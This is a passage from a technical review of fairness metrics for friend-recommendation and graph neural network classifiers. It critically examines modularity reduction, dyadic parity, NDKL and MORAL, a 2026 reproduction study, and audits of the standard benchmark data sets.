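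### Modularity reduction

Masrour, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Bursting the Filter Bubble*, wanted recommendations to create more ties across groups. They measured segregation by modularity, which was developed for community detection. It is the share of ties that stay within groups minus the share expected if people kept their numbers of ties but chose partners at random. For two groups,

Q = w − [s² + (1 − s)²],

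where w is the share of ties within groups and s is the minority's share of all tie ends.

They then add the predicted ties to the network and compare its modularity with that of a reference network, usually the true one:

modred = (Q_ref − Q_pred)/Q_ref.

A positive modred means that the algorithm predicts more cross-group ties than the reference network has, and a negative value means fewer. For example, if a network has a 20% minority, everyone has the same number of ties, and 84% of ties stay within groups, its modularity is 0.84 − 0.68 = 0.16. If the predictions lower the within-group share to 80%, modularity falls to 0.12 and modred is 0.25.

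Masrour and colleagues illustrate modularity by measuring how friendships divide by gender in the Dutch school class. Modularity fell from 0.3033 in the first snapshot to 0.0179 in the second. The paper describes values close to 1 as highly unfair, but modularity can't exceed 0.5 with two groups. For 17 girls and 9 boys who all have the same number of friends, the limit is about 0.45, so 0.3033 is about two thirds of the maximum.

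Modred can rise past 1, the value at which group membership has no overall association with who is tied to whom. Above 1, the predicted network has fewer same-group ties than chance would produce. On a Google+ network of 4,938 people, a standard fairness correction called equalized odds gave values between 3.2 and 3.9, which means the predicted network was two to three times as far from neutral as the original, in the opposite direction. Masrour and colleagues count these results as significant gains. The measure is also unstable when the reference network is nearly neutral, because it divides by a number close to zero. With the second school snapshot as reference, a change of 0.0179 in modularity would change modred by 1.

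Their own method, FLIP, trains two models against each other. One learns a position for each person that is useful for predicting ties, and the other predicts from two positions whether the people belong to the same group. The first model also learns to make that second prediction difficult. The team measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a true tie gets a higher score than a non-tie. On a Facebook network, FLIP was fairer but less accurate than the best ordinary method, with a modred of 0.35 compared with 0.09 and an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.95.

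### Dyadic parity

Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Dyadic Fairness*, proposed that the prediction for a pair should be independent of the sensitive attribute. In practice, researchers test this by comparing two kinds of pair:

gap = |P(suggested | same group) − P(suggested | different groups)|.

The accompanying method, FairAdj, learns to predict new ties while adjusting the weights of existing ones to reduce the gap. Dyadic parity became the usual standard for fair link prediction, although *On Dyadic Fairness* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) soon examined it critically.

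Dyadic parity is coarser than Rahman and colleagues' comparison of all pair types, because it puts majority–majority and minority–minority pairs into one class. In 2020, Masrour and colleagues had already distinguished "subgroup" protection, which concerns whether suggestions favour some groups over others, from "mixed" protection, which concerns only whether a tie crosses between groups. Their paper and most later research dealt with mixed protection.

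### The case against dyadic parity

Mattos, Lina and Silva (2025), in *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier*, argue that combining majority pairs and minority pairs into one same-group class can hide severe bias. It can hide more when the minority is smaller. Among 80 majority and 20 minority members there are 3,160 majority pairs, 190 minority pairs and 1,600 mixed pairs, ignoring direction. Suppose an algorithm suggests 64 mixed pairs and 134 same-group pairs. That is 4% of each class, so the gap is zero. But since minority pairs make up less than 6% of the same-group class, all 134 same-group suggestions could be majority pairs, and the algorithm would then never introduce two minority members to each other.

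Their second objection is that the gap ignores order. It stays the same if all the cross-group pairs move to the bottom of a list, although users look mostly at the top. Mattos and colleagues give an example of three lists of ten pairs that could all have the same gap, drawn from a network in which 50% of ties are within one group, 30% within the other and 20% between them. The first list contains too many pairs from one group. The second and third have the right proportions, but the second puts the same-group pairs first, while the third mixes the pairs well throughout.

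They also argue that correcting a graph neural network's representation of each person is not enough. Two people from different groups can receive nearly identical representations if their surroundings in the network are similar. The model then gives both almost the same score as a potential friend for a third person, even though one pair is same-group and the other is cross-group. This happens mainly when the two people's features don't distinguish them either. Equal scores are not unfair in themselves, but they are a problem for methods that need to raise the scores of one type of pair and not the other.

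### NDKL, step by step

Mattos and colleagues propose that a metric should treat every pair type separately, compare the list with the proportions in the existing network, and give more weight to the top. They chose normalised discounted Kullback–Leibler divergence (NDKL), which Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi had introduced in 2019 for LinkedIn's talent search. For the first K places of a ranking,

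NDKL = (1/Z) Σ_k D(π̂_k ‖ π)/log₂(k + 1).

Here π is the target distribution over pair types, π̂_k is the distribution among the first k pairs, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and Z is the sum of the weights 1/log₂(k + 1) for k from 1 to K. Lower values of the measure mean fairer recommendations.

In the table, AA means a pair within group A, AB a cross-group pair, and BB a pair within group B. The targets are 0.5 for AA, 0.2 for AB and 0.3 for BB. Both lists match these targets overall, with five AA, two AB and three BB pairs, but the second list puts the cross-group pairs last.

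| Place | Weight | Mixed list | Divergence so far | Cross-group last | Divergence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | AA | 0.693 | AA | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.631 | BB | 0.255 | BB | 0.255 |
| 3 | 0.500 | AB | 0.070 | AA | 0.227 |
| 4 | 0.431 | AA | 0.010 | AA | 0.259 |
| 5 | 0.387 | BB | 0.026 | BB | 0.224 |
| 6 | 0.356 | AA | 0.005 | AA | 0.227 |
| 7 | 0.333 | AA | 0.014 | BB | 0.229 |
| 8 | 0.315 | AB | 0.010 | AA | 0.223 |
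| 9 | 0.301 | BB | 0.006 | AB | 0.028 |
| 10 | 0.289 | AA | 0 | AB | 0 |

At place 3 in the mixed list, for example, each type has a third of the pairs, so the divergence is ⅓ ln(0.333/0.5) + ⅓ ln(0.333/0.2) + ⅓ ln(0.333/0.3) = 0.070. NDKL is the weighted average of the divergences, with weights that add up to 4.54. It is 0.20 for the mixed list and 0.31 for the other, whereas dyadic parity would not distinguish the two lists.

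The mixed list is about as fair as a list of ten can be, yet its score is well above zero. Mattos and colleagues give zero as the lower bound, reached when every opening stretch of the list matches the target. No list can do this because the first place holds only one pair. That place contributes three quarters of the mixed list's score, but its contribution shrinks as the list grows. With the same target and mixing, a list of 1,000 would score about 0.0075. NDKL values for lists of different lengths are therefore not comparable.

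### MORAL

Mattos and colleagues also designed a method, MORAL, that builds its ranking to suit this kind of metric:

1. Train a separate link predictor for each pair type, using only ties of that type.
2. Sort the candidate pairs of each type by score.
3. At each place in the final list, find which type would bring the list so far closest to the target, and add the best remaining pair of that type.

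MORAL was compared with nine other methods on six data sets. At 1,000 places, it had the lowest NDKL on all of them, between 0.01 and 0.04. The contrast between NDKL and dyadic parity is clearest for GraphAIR, a method that learns fair representations of people. On the Credit data, its dyadic gap was 0.00, but its NDKL was 0.67.

MORAL's advantage on NDKL comes largely from its design. Step 3 uses only the target and the types already in the list, so as long as no type runs out of candidates, the order of the types, and therefore the NDKL, is fixed before any model is trained. Comparing accuracy is more informative, but some of those results looked wrong. On two data sets, the first 1,000 suggestions from DetConstSort, a re-ranking method from the LinkedIn research, included no true ties, which is worse than guessing.

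### The 2026 reproduction

Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity*, tried to reproduce these results and found that the published code did not match the paper in several ways:

- The code calculated the target from the group labels of people, not from the types of existing ties.
- It computed the dyadic gap from the group of one person in each pair, without checking whether the other belonged to the same group.
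- MORAL's third step compared raw counts with the target instead of proportions.
- The code for NDKL was missing. The version that Mattos and colleagues later supplied had an extra normalising term and differed from the paper in how it computed the divergence.
- The paper did not explain how to choose the untied pairs that serve as wrong answers in the test.
- For Pokec, a Slovak social network, the sensitive attribute was sometimes gender and sometimes region.

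The first mismatch is the most serious because a different target changes what counts as fair. Oldenburg and colleagues corrected the code and repeated the comparison with three rival methods. MORAL again had the lowest or joint lowest NDKL in every comparison, to two decimals, but the rivals did far better than before. On the Facebook data, DetConstSort's share of correct suggestions rose from 0.00 to 0.97 and FairAdj's from 0.42 to 0.94. Much of MORAL's original lead in accuracy over these two methods was therefore an artefact of the uncorrected code.

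The table gives the results for the six data sets. Precision is the share of the first 1,000 suggestions that are true ties. Re-ranking is MORAL's third step.

| Data set | People | Attribute | Cross-group ties | NDKL before re-ranking | NDKL after | MORAL's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 30,000 | Age | 12% | 0.009 | 0.004 | 1.00 |
| Facebook | 1,045 | Gender | 42% | 0.028 | 0.008 | 0.97 |
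| German | 1,000 | Gender | 20% | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.95 |
| NBA | 403 | Nationality | 28% | 0.021 | 0.006 | 0.75 |
| Pokec-n | 66,569 | Gender | 54% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 1.00 |
| Pokec-z | 67,796 | Gender | 55% | 0.021 | 0.007 | 1.00 |

In German and Credit, the ties are constructed links between borrowers, not friendships. The figure for Pokec-z is uncertain. Oldenburg and colleagues put its cross-group ties at 5% in one table, but another table implies 55%. The lower value also appears in the 2025 paper, so it may be left over from a version that used region as the attribute. The choice of attribute matters a great deal, since the same friendships look almost completely segregated by one and slightly mixed by the other.

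The scores before re-ranking are already very low, and chance can explain most of them. If pairs of three types are drawn at random in the target proportions, the first k pairs diverge from the target by roughly 1/k on average. Over 1,000 places this gives an NDKL of about 0.02, close to the values in the table. Oldenburg and colleagues chose untied pairs with the same proportions of types as the true ties, so even a random order would do well. A real platform chooses from all possible pairs, whose proportions can be very different. MORAL reduced NDKL by two thirds on average, but in this test it was mostly smoothing out random variation.

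### A second measure

Because MORAL optimises the same divergence that NDKL measures, Oldenburg and colleagues also used attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF). They give each place in the ranking a share of the total attention, using the same weights as NDKL, and add up the attention that each pair type receives. AWRF is the sum of the absolute differences between these totals and the target. It ranges from 0 to nearly 2.

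In the mixed list above, AA pairs receive 53% of the attention, AB pairs 18% and BB pairs 29%. The differences from 50%, 20% and 30% add up to an AWRF of 0.06. In the list with cross-group pairs last, the shares are 57%, 13% and 30%, and AWRF is 0.15. The mixed list is therefore fairer by both measures.

NDKL and AWRF combine errors differently. NDKL adds a penalty at each position where the list up to that point departs from the target, and later positions don't cancel earlier penalties. AWRF compares only the totals, so a shortage of one type further down the list can offset an excess near the top, much as in Espín-Noboa and colleagues' mean error.

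MORAL scored between 0.001 and 0.003 on AWRF, lower than every rival on every data set. Its order of types is predetermined here too, so these scores are only weak evidence that the method does more than satisfy its own metric. On both Pokec data sets, DetConstSort had an AWRF of about 0.12, compared with 0.03 for the same predictions before any re-ranking. Its re-ranking, which was meant to improve fairness, had apparently made exposure less proportionate, and its NDKL of 0.02 to 0.03 did not reveal this.

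Oldenburg and colleagues also report that the dyadic gap barely changed when exposure moved from one group's pairs to the other's, which supports the objection to merging the two groups' pairs. However, their version of the gap is less sensitive than the original because it compares the average scores of same-group and cross-group pairs within the top 1,000. All these pairs have high scores, so the gap will be small even if very few of them are cross-group. Li and colleagues' parity, applied to all candidate pairs, would detect such a shortage.

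### The peak near 60%

Oldenburg and colleagues generated synthetic networks of 1,000 people with the DPAH model. They set the minority's share at six levels from 5% to 50% and varied each group's homophily from 0 to 1. For most minority sizes, MORAL's NDKL and AWRF were highest when about 60% of ties joined members of the same group. The excess of same-group ties over chance did not predict where the peak occurred.

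They recommend starting audits with networks of intermediate homophily, because many pairs of every type compete for exposure there, while at higher homophily some types become scarce.

A simpler explanation is that the peak comes from the metric. MORAL's NDKL depends almost entirely on the target, and it is highest when the target is spread evenly over the pair types, because any single pair in first place then departs furthest from it. With two groups of equal size and equal homophily, the three pair types are even when 67% of ties are within groups. With a tiny minority, there are practically only two types, which are even when 50% of ties are within groups. One would therefore expect a peak at about 60% even if the algorithm treated people no differently there. This also explains why the raw share of same-group ties matters more than the excess over chance, since the target is made of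 raw shares. An auditor who followed the recommendation might be choosing networks where the lowest possible score is high.

### Ten categories

The number of pair types rises quickly with the number of groups. If direction doesn't matter, m groups give m(m + 1)/2 types. Oldenburg and colleagues divided the ages in the Credit data into up to ten bands, which gave up to 55 types, and trained a predictor for each type.

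The dyadic gap stayed around 0.0001. NDKL and AWRF rose steadily with the number of types, while precision stayed between 0.97 and 1.00. Oldenburg and colleagues conclude that balancing exposure becomes harder with more types, but acknowledge that some of the rise in NDKL comes from how the measure accumulates penalties. Chance also has a large effect. After k places, a random sequence drawn in the right proportions diverges from the target by about (T − 1)/(2k), where T is the number of types. At a given place far down the list, the divergence is therefore about 27 times as large with 55 types as with three. Scores from studies that use different numbers of age bands are not directly comparable.

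Training 55 predictors also takes a lot of computation, and some of them have very few ties to train on. Mattos and colleagues avoided this on Cora, a network with several categories, by training one model per category instead of one per pair. On Cora, MORAL's NDKL was 0.047, against 0.048 to 0.054 for three other methods, so its advantage almost disappeared.

### Can these tests detect a cost of fairness?

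Both papers conclude that MORAL improves fairness with little loss of accuracy. Precision at 1,000 is a poor measure of that loss. On Credit and both Pokec data sets, MORAL, DetConstSort and Fairwalk all had a precision of 1.00 in the reproduction. Pokec-n has 361,932 ties, so even a test set with a tenth of them contains about 36,000 correct answers, and the algorithm needs to find only the 1,000 easiest. A re-ranking method could replace many of its best suggestions with worse ones and still have a precision of 1.00.

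The size of the test set may have limited precision on the NBA data set. Mattos and colleagues set aside 20% of ties for the final test, but Oldenburg and colleagues describe the split as 10%. With 7,434 ties, a 10% test set would contain about 743 correct answers, so precision at 1,000 places could not exceed roughly 0.74. The reported precision is 0.75, so either the methods had reached the maximum or the test set was larger than described. A 10% split would limit precision to about 0.6 on the synthetic networks, which have about 6,000 ties each. Oldenburg and colleagues attribute the low precision there to uninformative features, but this limit could be part of the reason.

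They also compared the same predictions before and after re-ranking, which is the right way to isolate any loss of precision it causes. However, they report only the fairness measures for that comparison.

The length of the list is another limitation. Both papers rank all candidate pairs in one list for the whole network, whereas a platform shows each user a separate list. A thousand pairs can include at most 2,000 people, or 3% of those in Pokec-n, so the other 97% could receive badly skewed suggestions without affecting the score.

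### Five measures, four targets

The measures differ in what counts as a fair set of suggestions. The table shows the mix of suggestions that would satisfy each measure in the earlier example network, which has a 20% minority and the same number of friends for everyone. In that network, 90% of a majority member's friends are from the majority, and 60% of a minority member's friends are from the minority.

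| Measure | Majority–majority | Cross-group | Minority–minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDKL and AWRF | 72% | 16% | 12% |
| Equal rates for all pair types | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Equal counts for all pair types | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Dyadic parity | Any split of 68% | 32% | Any split of 68% |

Modularity reduction has no row because it sets no target and simply rewards more cross-group ties.

NDKL and AWRF take their target from existing ties. In this network only 16% of ties cross between groups, half of what random mixing would give, and a recommender that continued this pattern exactly would get the best possible score. A recommender that brought the groups together would score worse on both measures. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that a low score shows only that the algorithm hasn't amplified the network's bias, not that the bias has been corrected. The formulas accept any target, though,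 so a researcher who wants to reduce segregation could use the 64–32–4 split instead.

Minority members fill 20% of the places in the suggested pairs under both of these targets (12% plus half of 16%, or 4% plus half of 32%). The targets differ only in whom minority members are paired with, so the minority's visibility can't be used to choose between them.

Existing ties may not reflect what people would have chosen for themselves. Saxena and colleagues point out that data from online networks include friendships that began with the platform's own suggestions. If an earlier algorithm favoured same-group pairs, its effects become part of both the fairness target and the hidden ties that researchers use to measure accuracy. A newer algorithm that suggested suitable friends from the other group would then score lower on both fairness and accuracy.

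## Test data for graph neural networks and its audits, 2020 to 2026

Fairness measures for classifying people are simpler than those for recommending friends, because each prediction concerns one person instead of a pair. The test data are a harder problem than the measures. Most researchers who build fair graph neural networks test them on some of the same six data sets, and three of these contain no observed ties between people. An audit in 2024 found that models that ignored the ties could match or beat models that used them.

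### The two gaps

Researchers usually score these classifiers by the statistical parity gap and the equal opportunity gap. The first is the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions, and the second is the same difference measured only among people whose true label is positive.

German, one of the six data sets, describes 1,000 bank clients. Of these, 499 of the 690 men and 201 of the 310 women are good credit risks. The table compares three classifiers on these clients. The third, which is invented, approves 450 good-risk men, 60 bad-risk men, 161 good-risk women and 49 bad-risk women.

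| Classifier | Men approved | Women approved | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 72.3% | 64.8% | 7.5 points | 0 | 100% |
| Approves everyone | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| Invented | 73.9% | 67.7% | 6.2 points | 10.1 points | 80.2% |

A classifier that makes no mistakes has a parity gap of 7.5 points because the groups differ in their labels. The hypothetical classifier has a smaller parity gap, although it rejects a fifth of the good-risk women and only a tenth of the good-risk men. Approving everyone gives a perfect score on both measures but is useless to the bank, so low gaps mean little until one has checked that the model distinguishes good risks from bad ones.

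In *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021) used a different standard, counterfactual fairness, which requires a person's result to stay the same if only her sensitive attribute changes. The usual score is the percentage of predictions that change when a researcher flips the attribute. Their method, NIFTY, trains a graph neural network to give each person and a copy of her with the attribute flipped the same representation.

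A model can do well on the counterfactual score and badly on the two gaps, or the reverse. *Debiasing Graph Representation Learning based on Information Bottleneck* (2024) reports that NIFTY had a counterfactual score of 0.1 on the Credit data but a parity gap of 9.8 points. On the German data, another method, FairVGNN, had a parity gap of 1.4 points but a counterfactual score of 13. The NIFTY result can arise because flipping a person's recorded age group leaves her payment history and neighbours unchanged, and a model can still use those to treat the groups differently.

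### The six standard data sets

*Say No to the Discrimination* (Dai and Wang, 2020) introduced three of the data sets and a method called FairGNN. FairGNN trains a classifier against an adversary, which is trained to predict each person's group from the classifier's internal representation of that person. Agarwal and colleagues added the other three data sets a few months later.

| Data set | People | Ties | What a tie means | Sensitive attribute | Label |
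|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1,000 | 21,742 | Similar credit accounts | Gender | Good or bad credit risk |
| Bail, or Recidivism | 18,876 | 311,870 | Similar criminal record and demographics | Race | Bail or re-offending |
| Credit | 30,000 | 1,421,858 | Similar spending and payments | Age, split at 25 | Default on a card payment |
| Pokec-z | 67,797 | 617,958 | Friendship on Pokec | Region | Working field |
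| Pokec-n | 66,569 | 517,047 | Friendship on Pokec | Region | Working field |
| NBA | 403 | 10,621 | Connection on Twitter | US or overseas | Salary above the median |

German, Bail and Credit are semi-synthetic. They began as tables of records with no ties between people, and researchers added the ties by joining people whose recorded features were similar. In a 2026 version of German, for example, each client has ties to the ten clients with the most similar records.

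The Pokec and NBA ties come from social media. The two Pokec samples cover different provinces of Slovakia. In each sample, the sensitive attribute is which of two regions a user lives in. Fewer than 5% of Pokec ties connect users in different regions.

Data sets with the same name can differ between papers. Credit has 1.42 million ties in the table above, 304,754 in *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (2025) and 200,526 in another benchmark. For Bail, counting each tie in the table in both directions and adding a tie from every person to themselves gives exactly the 642,616 ties listed in the same 2025 benchmark. No such adjustment reconciles the Credit figures, so some of these papers must have used different networks.

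Researchers also disagree about what the Bail label means. Some describe the task as deciding who gets bail, although all the defendants in the data had been released. *Mitigating Bias in Graph Hyperdimensional Computing* (2025) describes the label as whether the defendant re-offended while on release. The same paper says that NBA ties join players with similar on-court statistics, although Dai and Wang collected the ties from Twitter.

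### The audit of 2024

Dai and Wang tested whether ties matter by training one model with them and one without on each of their three data sets. The model without ties was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that uses only a person's own features, and the other was a graph convolutional network (GCN), the most common type of graph neural network. On Pokec-z, accuracy rose from 65.3% with the MLP to 70.2% with the GCN, but the parity gap also grew, from 3.8 to 9.9 points. The field is motivated by this pattern, in which ties make predictions more accurate but less fair.

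Qian, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*, repeated the comparison on all six.

| Data set | Accuracy: MLP | Accuracy: GCN | Parity gap: MLP | Parity gap: GCN | Equal opportunity gap: MLP | Equal opportunity gap: GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.4% | 71.5% | 7.3 | 36.7 | 3.3 | 28.8 |
| Bail | 88.1% | 84.5% | 0.8 | 7.4 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
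| Credit | 76.9% | 73.6% | 2.3 | 11.5 | 1.8 | 9.6 |
| Pokec-z | 65.2% | 69.4% | 2.8 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| Pokec-n | 67.4% | 70.2% | 6.6 | 7.8 | 8.7 | 11.6 |
| NBA | 67.3% | 72.0% | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 3.3 |

On the three semi-synthetic data sets, the ties didn't meaningfully improve accuracy, and on two of them the GCN was more than three points less accurate than the MLP. Qian and colleagues explain that the ties only repeat information already in the features. FairGNN and NIFTY, which try to correct the bias that ties introduce, were less accurate than the MLP on all three. A fair graph method that outperforms an ordinary GCN on such data may therefore only be correcting bias that a model would avoid by ignoring the ties.

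The shares of each type of tie that Qian and colleagues list imply that about 59% of ties in German join people with the same credit-risk label, close to the 58% expected from group sizes alone. But 80% join people of the same gender, compared with 57% expected by chance. Averaging over a client's neighbours therefore gives a GCN much information about the client's gender and almost none about credit risk, which would explain a parity gap of 37 points.

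On Bail, the MLP is clearly more accurate than the GCN, but whether it is fairer depends on the measure. Recalculating from the group counts gives a parity gap of 7.5 points for a classifier that makes no mistakes, which is the real difference between the groups. The GCN's gap of 7.4 points is close to that difference, and the MLP's gap is smaller. The two models are level on equal opportunity, which allows for the difference between the groups.

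Qian and colleagues conclude that the ties in all six data sets lack useful information. Their results contradict this for the two Pokec data sets and NBA, where the GCN is 3 to 5 points more accurate than the MLP. A better objection to these three is that the GCN adds little bias, which leaves little for a method designed to remove such bias to correct. On NBA, FairGNN did roughly what its designers intended, with higher accuracy than the MLP (70.3%) and a smaller parity gap (1.9 points).

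### Rules for choosing the trained model

Qian and colleagues also found that researchers had used three different rules for choosing which pass of training to report:

- The threshold rule discards passes with low accuracy or AUC on the validation set and takes the fairest of the rest. FairGNN's code uses it.
- The lowest-loss rule takes the pass with the smallest validation error, without looking at fairness. NIFTY's code uses it.
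- The highest-AUC rule takes the pass that best ranks people with positive labels above people with negative ones. Agarwal and colleagues used it for FairGNN when they compared it with NIFTY.

Agarwal and colleagues had therefore used different rules for their own method and its rival. Qian and colleagues ran NIFTY on the German data set under all three rules. The parity gap was 2.6 points with the threshold rule, 8.2 with the lowest-loss rule and 5.6 with the highest-AUC rule.

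The size of the effect is convincing, but its direction is less so because it changed when Qian and colleagues reported the same comparison again in an appendix. This time, the lowest-loss rule gave the smallest gap of the three (1.1 points) and the highest-AUC rule gave the largest (6.9). Some of the difference between rules on the German data set is probably luck, since the test set has only 250 people.

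On the NBA data set, selecting the model with the highest AUC led to a FairGNN model that predicted a low salary for every player. Both fairness gaps were zero, and accuracy was 48%. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can rank players well and still put all of them below the cut-off.

As a common standard, Qian and colleagues proposed a rule that works as follows:

1. Find the best accuracy, AUC and F1 score that any pass reached on the validation set. (F1 is high when the model finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms.)
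2. Keep the passes that reach at least 95% of the best value on all three.
3. Among these, choose the pass with the smallest sum of the two gaps.
4. Lower the requirement to 94%, then 93% and so on down to 90%, and switch to another pass whenever it has a smaller sum.

Any pass that meets the 95% requirement also meets the 90% one, so the steps in between make no difference, except in ties. The rule selects the fairest pass that reaches 90% of the best values. If the best accuracy was 80%, accuracy may fall by 8 points for a small gain in fairness.

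When most labels are positive, the rule also favors a model that predicts "yes" for everyone over any model that makes distinctions. Predicting "yes" for everyone gives good accuracy and a good F1 score, can give a good AUC too for the reason just given, and makes the gaps zero. This seems to have happened to the MLP on Credit, where 78% of people don't default.

The standard deviations suggest that the MLP predicted "no default" for everyone in four of its five runs on Credit. Its parity gap averaged 2.26 with a standard deviation of 4.51, and its equal opportunity gap averaged 1.78 with a standard deviation of 3.56. If the standard deviation is computed by dividing by five rather than four, five non-negative numbers have a standard deviation of at most twice their mean, and they reach that limit only if four of them are zero. Both gaps are at the limit, allowing for rounding. The accuracy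 is also consistent with this explanation. Predicting "no default" for everyone is 77.9% accurate, and four runs at 77.9% plus one at 73.0% give approximately the reported mean of 76.9% and standard deviation of 1.9.

In four of five runs, the MLP apparently didn't classify anyone. In the fifth, it had a parity gap of about 11 points and an accuracy of 73%, almost the same as the GCN. The audit's criticism of the Credit ties still partly holds, because the GCN gained nothing from them, but its finding that the MLP was fairer on Credit does not. Bail remains the strongest evidence that constructed ties can make a model worse.

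Later papers have no common rule for choosing settings. The 2025 benchmark on knowledge graphs compares three rules, one of which maximizes accuracy plus F1 minus half the sum of the two gaps, so a one-point gain in accuracy offsets a two-point increase in either gap. In *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks*, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues (2026) choose the settings with the highest validation accuracy among those with a parity gap under 20%.

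### New data from the audit

Qian and colleagues also built seven new data sets, in which ties were supposed to improve accuracy and increase bias. Two of them come from a generator that sorts people by both group and label. That makes four kinds of people, such as minority members with a positive label, and ten types of tie between them. The generator works in four steps:

1. Draw each person's group and label together, with a chosen probability for each of the four combinations.
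2. Draw one set of random features whose average depends on the label, and another whose average depends on the group.
3. Join the two sets, so that each person's features carry some information about both.
4. For every pair of people, add a tie with the probability chosen for that type of pair.

More ties among people of one kind should help a GCN recognise that kind, and more ties between people with different labels should make it less accurate. In the data set Syn-1, all four kinds are equally common, but two people of the same kind are two to eight times as likely to be tied as two people of different kinds. The GCN was 87.0% accurate with a parity gap of 11.0 points, and the MLP was 78.8% accurate with a gap of 1.8 points. FairGNN reduced the GCN's gap to 1.8 points and kept most of its accuracy (85.1%).

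Three more data sets are altered versions of German, Bail and Credit. Qian and colleagues removed ties of types they considered harmful and added ties between randomly chosen people of the same kind. In German, for instance, they removed 4,000 ties between men with different labels and added 2,500 ties within the other types they wanted to strengthen. Two numbers in their text are incorrect. They reported removing 30,000 ties from Credit and adding 4,000 ties to Bail in one batch, but the totals imply 300,000 and 9,000.

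These changes depend on the true labels, and the description doesn't mention excluding people in the test set, so the ties contain information about the test labels. On Credit, the GCN's AUC rose from 67.6% to 91.5%, although the researchers had collected no new information about the borrowers. The MLP's scores stayed the same because it doesn't use ties. Such data can show whether a method removes bias from informative ties, but not whether a bank should use a graph neural network at all, because the researchers chose in advance to make the ties informative.

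In the Bail data set, the alterations also made ties more segregated by race. Qian and colleagues removed 40,000 ties between Black and white defendants who shared a label, and added ties only between defendants of the same race. Based on their tie shares, about 52% of ties joined people of the same race before the change, close to what would be expected by chance, and about 66% did afterwards.

The ties in the last two new data sets are real Twitter follows. Occupation contains 6,951 users in computer science or psychology, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Sport contains 3,508 basketball and baseball players, with race as the sensitive attribute and the sport as the label. Both use a language model's numerical summary of each person's tweets as features.

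In the Sport data set, race nearly determines the label. Of 1,763 white players, 1,627 play baseball, while 1,627 of 1,745 Black players play basketball. The next table compares the parity gap of a perfect classifier, calculated from counts like these, with the gaps of the two models.

| Data set | No mistakes | MLP | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syn-1 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 11.0 |
| Syn-2 | 11.7 | 10.5 | 22.0 |
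| German, new ties | 7.5 | 7.3 | 24.5 |
| Bail, new ties | 7.5 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| Credit, new ties | 5.6 | 2.3 | 16.9 |
| Occupation | 33.5 | 21.4 | 25.2 |
| Sport | 85.5 | 30.4 | 81.1 |

Qian and colleagues treat the large gaps in all seven data sets as a sign that ties amplify bias. This is reasonable for the five data sets with artificial ties, where the GCN's gap is larger than the true difference between the groups, but in Occupation and Sport the GCN's gap is smaller than the true difference. The GCN has a bigger gap than the MLP on Sport mainly because it is more accurate (95% versus 67%).

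To remove the parity gap on Sport, a method would have to predict the same share of baseball players in each race, which would limit its accuracy to about 57% with no clear benefit to anyone. The equal opportunity gap is a more sensible measure here, and by that measure the GCN (3.5 points) was fairer than the MLP (9.0 points).

### Ten methods on seven data sets

Qian and colleagues tested only two fair graph methods. In *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested ten, seven for group fairness and three for individual fairness. They used five of the six standard data sets (all but NBA) and added two new co-author networks from the research database AMiner. The AMiner networks have 39,424 and 129,726 researchers. The sensitive attribute in both is the continent where a researcher works, and the label is the researcher's field. Dong and colleagues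 ran each method three times and chose the settings with the lowest validation loss.

No group fairness method was best overall. FairVGNN had the highest AUC on both Pokec samples and Credit, and FairGNN had the highest on Bail and the smaller AMiner network. Fairwalk and CrossWalk, two random-walk methods that don't use people's features, often had the smallest parity gaps. Dong and colleagues suggest that these methods avoid bias in the features. That may be true on Pokec-z, where Fairwalk reduced the gap from 5.5 to 0.6 points and lost less than two points of AUC compared with an ordinary random-walk method. On German, though, CrossWalk's AUC was 51%, barely better than random guessing, which would also have no parity gap.

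Dong and colleagues also found that fairness need not reduce accuracy. On Pokec-z, FairGNN had a higher AUC than the plain GCN (69.5% against 64.2%) and a much smaller parity gap (2.1 against 10.4 points). But the benchmark has no model that ignores ties. In Qian and colleagues' tests, the MLP, which ignores them, had an AUC of 72.5% on German and 71.4% on Credit, higher than every group-fairness method and baseline that Dong and colleagues tested on those data sets. The set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the benchmark left out a strong competitor.

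The tests of individual fairness used three measures. The first adds up the differences between people's predictions, weighted by how similar the people are. The second checks whether the people most similar to someone in the data also have the most similar predictions. The third compares the weighted sums of two groups. The methods InFoRM, REDRESS and GUIDE each generally did best on the measure it was designed to optimize, and the plain GCN had the highest AUC on six of the seven data sets.

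Many methods needed too much memory for the larger networks. Of the seven group fairness methods, only Fairwalk, CrossWalk and NIFTY produced results on all seven data sets. Dong and colleagues calculated the overall rankings on data sets where memory didn't run out. If that means data sets on which every method finished, the rankings depend entirely on German, Bail and Credit, the three with constructed ties.

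Some of the lowest reported gaps can't be averages of absolute values. The standard deviation of three non-negative numbers is at most 1.73 times their mean, yet the winning parity gaps were 0.21 ± 1.63 points on Pokec-n and 0.18 ± 1.78 on German. These may be averages of signed gaps, in which runs favouring opposite groups cancelled out. The typical gap in a single run would then be between 1 and 2 points, and several of the winners would be indistinguishable from each other.

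### Noise in small groups

Suppose a test set has 25 people with a positive label in each group, and the model finds each of them with a probability of 50%. The standard error of the equal opportunity gap is

√(0.5 × 0.5/25 + 0.5 × 0.5/25) = 0.14,

or 14 percentage points. Because the gap is an absolute value, errors in opposite directions don't average out to zero. A model that treats both groups exactly alike would have an average measured gap of about 11 points. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take 1,250 people with a positive label in each group.

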